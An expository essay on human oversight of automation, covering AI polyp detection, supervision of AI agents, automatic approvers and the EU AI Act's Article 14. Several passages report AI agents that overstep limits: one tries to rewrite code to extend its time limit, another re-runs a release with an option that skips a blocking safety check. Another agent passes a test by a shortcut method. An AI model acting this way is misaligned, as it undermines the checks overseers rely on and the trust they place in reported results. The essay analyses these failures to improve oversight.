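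van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter replying to the Polish study, see a shift of skill rather than a simple loss. Endoscopists who spend less effort on spotting polyps may spend more on exposing the lining and deciding what to remove. The letter recommends that hospitals measure detection with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI off. Separate measurement is clearly worthwhile, because good results with AI can hide a decline in the endoscopist's own searching.

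The case for practice with the AI off is less clear. No study has randomly assigned endoscopists to either AI-free periods or constant AI and compared their skills. After the Polish centres introduced AI, they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it. If AI did cause the decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also worked both with and without AI, and they kept their skill. The effect of unaided work may depend on what people do during it, for example whether anyone tells them what they missed.

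Another remedy is to show clinicians the AI's opinion only after they have looked for themselves. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This protected their independence but also led them to reject some good advice. The experiment did not test whether they kept their skills for longer.

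In colonoscopy, an endoscopist who looks first without AI and then with it has to examine the bowel twice. In a trial reported in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Miss Rate of Colorectal Neoplasia*, Wallace and colleagues (2022) gave each patient one examination with AI and one without, in random order. The first examination missed 32.4% of the adenomas found across both when it was done without AI, and 15.5% when it was done with AI. A second examination with AI would therefore find many adenomas that an unaided first one missed, but few hospitals could afford to do every colonoscopy twice.

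A machine can also help endoscopists search without drawing a box around each polyp, so that they still have to find the polyps themselves. Endoscopists who look more often at the edges of the screen tend to find more adenomas. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports a randomised trial with 400 patients in which a system tracked the endoscopist's eyes and gave feedback on where they were looking. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with the feedback and 39.2% without it, and the examinations took about the same time. The true gain could plausibly be from 4 to 24 percentage points, and the feedback made little difference to detection of advanced adenomas. The trial measured detection while the feedback was on, so it is not clear whether endoscopists would keep searching as widely without it.

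## AI agents that act on computers and laboratory equipment

Polyp software draws boxes on a picture the endoscopist is already looking at, so the endoscopist sees every one. People who use AI agents often see much less of the machine's work. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run programs, change files, send messages or operate instruments as well as answer questions. The user gives it a goal in ordinary words and may not look again until it has finished.

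The agent works in a loop. The model reads the goal and writes a command, known as a tool call, such as a request to open a file. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes its next tool call. This continues until the model finishes or stops to ask a question, or until someone interrupts it.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that users of agents delegate discretion as well as action. An autopilot holds a heading the pilot selected, but an agent works out how to reach the goal. It can misread the goal, make a bad plan, or carry out a good plan badly. When the company Sakana AI tested an agent for automating research, some experiments ran past the time limit the testers had set. The agent tried to rewrite the code to extend the limit, when it should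 have shortened the experiments.

### Four places for the person

Suppose an online shop's checkout page has become slow, and an engineer asks an agent to find the cause, fix it and put the fix live. The agent makes 60 tool calls in ten minutes. Forty only read code and records, 15 edit files or run tests, and five affect the live shop. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the engineer's job can vary.

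| Arrangement | What the engineer does | Decisions | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | Accepts or refuses each tool call that changes or runs something | 20 | Unlimited, but the agent waits |
| Watching | Follows the work and interrupts if something looks wrong | Up to 60 | About 10 seconds |
| Steering | Corrects the plan and sets limits before the agent starts | About 5 | Several minutes |
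| Doing part of the work | Takes the agent's fix, puts it live for a few customers, checks for errors and then extends it to everyone | About 5 | A few minutes, with the results in view |

If the engineer spends a minute on each approval, the ten-minute job takes half an hour. Three seconds on each would add only one minute, but nobody can check a database change in three seconds.

Now suppose an automatic safety check blocks the release, and the agent runs the release command again with an option that skips the check. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes this failure in an example adapted from the company's log of agent incidents. An engineer who approves each action would see one more request, almost identical to the one before. An engineer who is watching would have a few seconds to notice the added option. Steering would prevent the failure if the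 engineer had thought to forbid skipping checks. An engineer who was making the release personally would see the failed check and have to decide what to do about it.

Only the last arrangement has the engineer carry out any of the action. Even this is traded control rather than shared control.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, because if one request in 100 were dangerous, a user could refuse every dangerous one and still accept 93% overall. Anthropic doesn't say how many dangerous requests people accept, which is the figure that matters.

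Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code in fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026.

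Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, and more encouraging than the flight simulation in which people stopped checking the engine. But some increase was likely anyway, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 32% because the user wanted to correct it or supply missing technical information. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it. None of these figures measures how many mistakes users missed.

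Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. Some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. An agent can partly make up for this lower involvement by asking questions. Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Like Waymo's remote assistance, these questions do not help with mistakes that the software fails to detect.

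### The right number by the wrong method

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary data analysis. They describe three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it during the work, and steering it beforehand.

The case for auditing comes from a task in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent's answer was close enough to the correct one to pass the test, but the researchers found from the record of its work that it had used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. The same shortcut could easily give a wrong answer on another set of flies.

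Such records can take a long time to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, a total of 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages at a normal speed would take about half an hour. Asking the agent to explain what it did is quicker, but the explanation may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

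The laboratory's lead researcher used a simple plot of a fly's left and right front legs for monitoring. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't, the researcher can quickly see that something has gone wrong. But the plot can miss some errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this when moving data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks normal.

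The plot is useful because the researcher knows how a fly walks and which mistakes to look for. A supervisor without that knowledge could not interpret its two wavy lines. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so the case is better evidence of what a monitoring display should show than of how well people would use one while an agent is running.

To steer the agent, the scientists had to decide how much of the method to put in the instructions. The agent filled gaps in brief instructions with its own assumptions, but when the instructions were detailed, the scientists worried that they had already done the important thinking themselves. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

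That worry makes sense for a test of the agent's ability, but in everyday work, having the scientist do the thinking could be an advantage. A scientist who specifies the method is still choosing the actions, and the laboratory experiments on automation gave better support for keeping people involved in choosing actions than in carrying them out.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the agent, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. They argue that companies tend to provide pause buttons and approval requests without the information people need to use them well. Their examples support this, but come from one laboratory and so can't show how common such failures are.

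The laboratory's tasks involved only data. A scientist can rerun a faulty analysis but can't separate two chemicals once an agent has mixed them. When an agent operates laboratory equipment, an audit may therefore come too late, and interrupting the agent could itself be dangerous if it stops the cooling of a reaction. It would make sense to require approval just before an irreversible step and to build limits on temperature and quantity into the equipment, much as a surgical robot limits where the saw can go.

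Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible. The sample included a group of actions for moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. On a ten-point scale, the company's model rated this group 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. The low autonomy score suggests that the agents were mostly following explicit instructions. Anthropic could not always tell whether the actions in its sample were real or simulated.

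### Learning to program with an assistant

A supervisor who spots a problem in an agent's code also has to understand the code well enough to fix it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people develop that understanding when AI helps them. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a set of tools for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions, while the rest worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

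People who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to InfoQ (2026). They finished the two tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but all of them finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although InfoQ describes them as mostly junior.

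The gap in quiz scores was about 0.75 standard deviations, though with so few people the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3. The measured gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

They also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

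| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find errors and check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
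| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Two people let the assistant write the code and still got the best scores because they then made sure they understood it. People who relied on the assistant to find their errors learned least. This suggests working through a problem matters more than typing the solution. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have scored well anyway.

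The experiment used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because users of an agent don't have to work out what to ask. The experiment also measured what people learned in about half an hour, so it can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, as the Polish endoscopists may have done.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble stopping people from using AI. In an early trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after a stricter warning. An employer who schedules regular practice without AI may have the same problem.

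### Endsley's ironies of AI

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) extended Bainbridge's argument to machine learning with five ironies. The claim that AI is still not very intelligent is now the most outdated. Endsley wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase information it already had, and that machine learning copes poorly with new situations. By early 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, and newer models can do more. Endsley also expected that AI would not take over whole tasks, but Waymo's taxis now do all of the driving within their operating areas.

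Endsley claimed that people understand AI less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. That claim has held up, though partly for a different reason. Endsley expected systems to keep learning during use, making users' understanding of them outdated. Today's models mostly stay fixed between releases, but companies release new ones often and keep changing the products around them, which has much the same effect.

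Ironically, as AI becomes more capable, people get worse at compensating for its shortcomings. Endsley cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. The evidence from coding agents is mixed, because experienced users interrupt the agents more but also let them do more without approval.

Endsley also argued that the limits and biases of AI are harder to notice when the AI is more intelligent. The fruit fly analysis fits this argument, because its final answer contained no sign of the faulty method.

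The remaining irony is that natural language makes it harder to judge whether AI is trustworthy. Endsley cites a test in which ChatGPT produced false accounts on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. That result is weak evidence about current models, but the argument still applies to agents because a fluent account of their work reads the same whether or not it is accurate. When Anthropic built an automatic approver for Claude Code, it removed the agent's explanations from the approver's input in case they led it to a bad decision.

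### The case for automatic approval

An engineer who runs five agents that each need approval twice a minute has six seconds for each request. Companies could hire more reviewers, but that would use up much of the time the agents save. People also make mistakes, as Waymo's remote worker did with the school bus. An engineer who makes a release by hand can type the wrong server name. An automatic check doesn't get tired and can examine every action before it runs.

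Anthropic tested its automatic approver on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The approver also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. The programmer Simon Willison notes a more recent figure of 11%.

The first stage of Anthropic's approver, used alone, missed only about 7% of the 52 dangerous actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a second stage nearly eliminated the unnecessary blocks but let more dangerous actions through. The designers of the F-16's ground avoidance system and of automatic emergency braking faced the same trade-off.

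It is hard to say whether a person would do better. Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any that everybody missed. The company also did not test people on the same cases while they approved actions at a normal pace. Willison is convinced that automatic approval is better than constant requests, because "confirmation fatigue is real". This is probably right for routine work, since a person who clicks through hundreds of requests provides little protection, and automatic approval leaves that person more time for the few important ones.

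The automatic approver's mistakes suggest which questions are worth putting to the user. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user can easily say whether they agree, so it is worth interrupting them to ask. Anthropic's system returns to the user only after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. The company says that automatic approval should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

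Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. An attacker who finds a way past an automatic approver can use the same method against everyone who relies on that software. Human reviewers differ more from one another, though an attacker can also expect many of them to click "approve".

### Article 14 and meaningful human control

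The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in some regulated products. An agent that maintains an online shop would probably not count as high-risk.

Under current EU law, as given in the European Commission's online edition of *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse what it does, and stop it in a safe state. In the checkout example, stopping the agent halfway through a database change could leave the shop broken, so a stop button would need a way to undo or finish the change.

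No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

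Article 14 mostly concerns what the overseer must be able to do if something goes wrong. It does not require the overseer to choose or carry out any of the system's ordinary actions, so someone who has only ever watched the system could fill the role. On automation bias, it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but research on complacency has found that instructions do not prevent it. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though this rule has exemptions for policing and border control.

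A strict regulator could still interpret the article as requiring more. The text requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" and that the measures suit the system's risks and autonomy. If tests showed that overseers regularly missed failures, a regulator could argue that the design did not comply.

"Meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, can require more of designers. Endsley uses "meaningful control" to mean that people can maintain situation awareness and correct the system in time. Endsley suggests keeping them engaged by dividing the work so that they have meaningful roles and maintain their expertise. Abbink, who argues for shared steering, co-wrote one of the papers Endsley cites on the subject.

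Article 14's approach would give the engineer with the slow checkout page a clear display and a safe way to stop the agent. Endsley's would also involve checking whether the engineer still handles enough releases to recognise a bad one. That is a better question but harder to put into law, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a person's role is meaningful, whereas an inspector can test a stop button in an afternoon.
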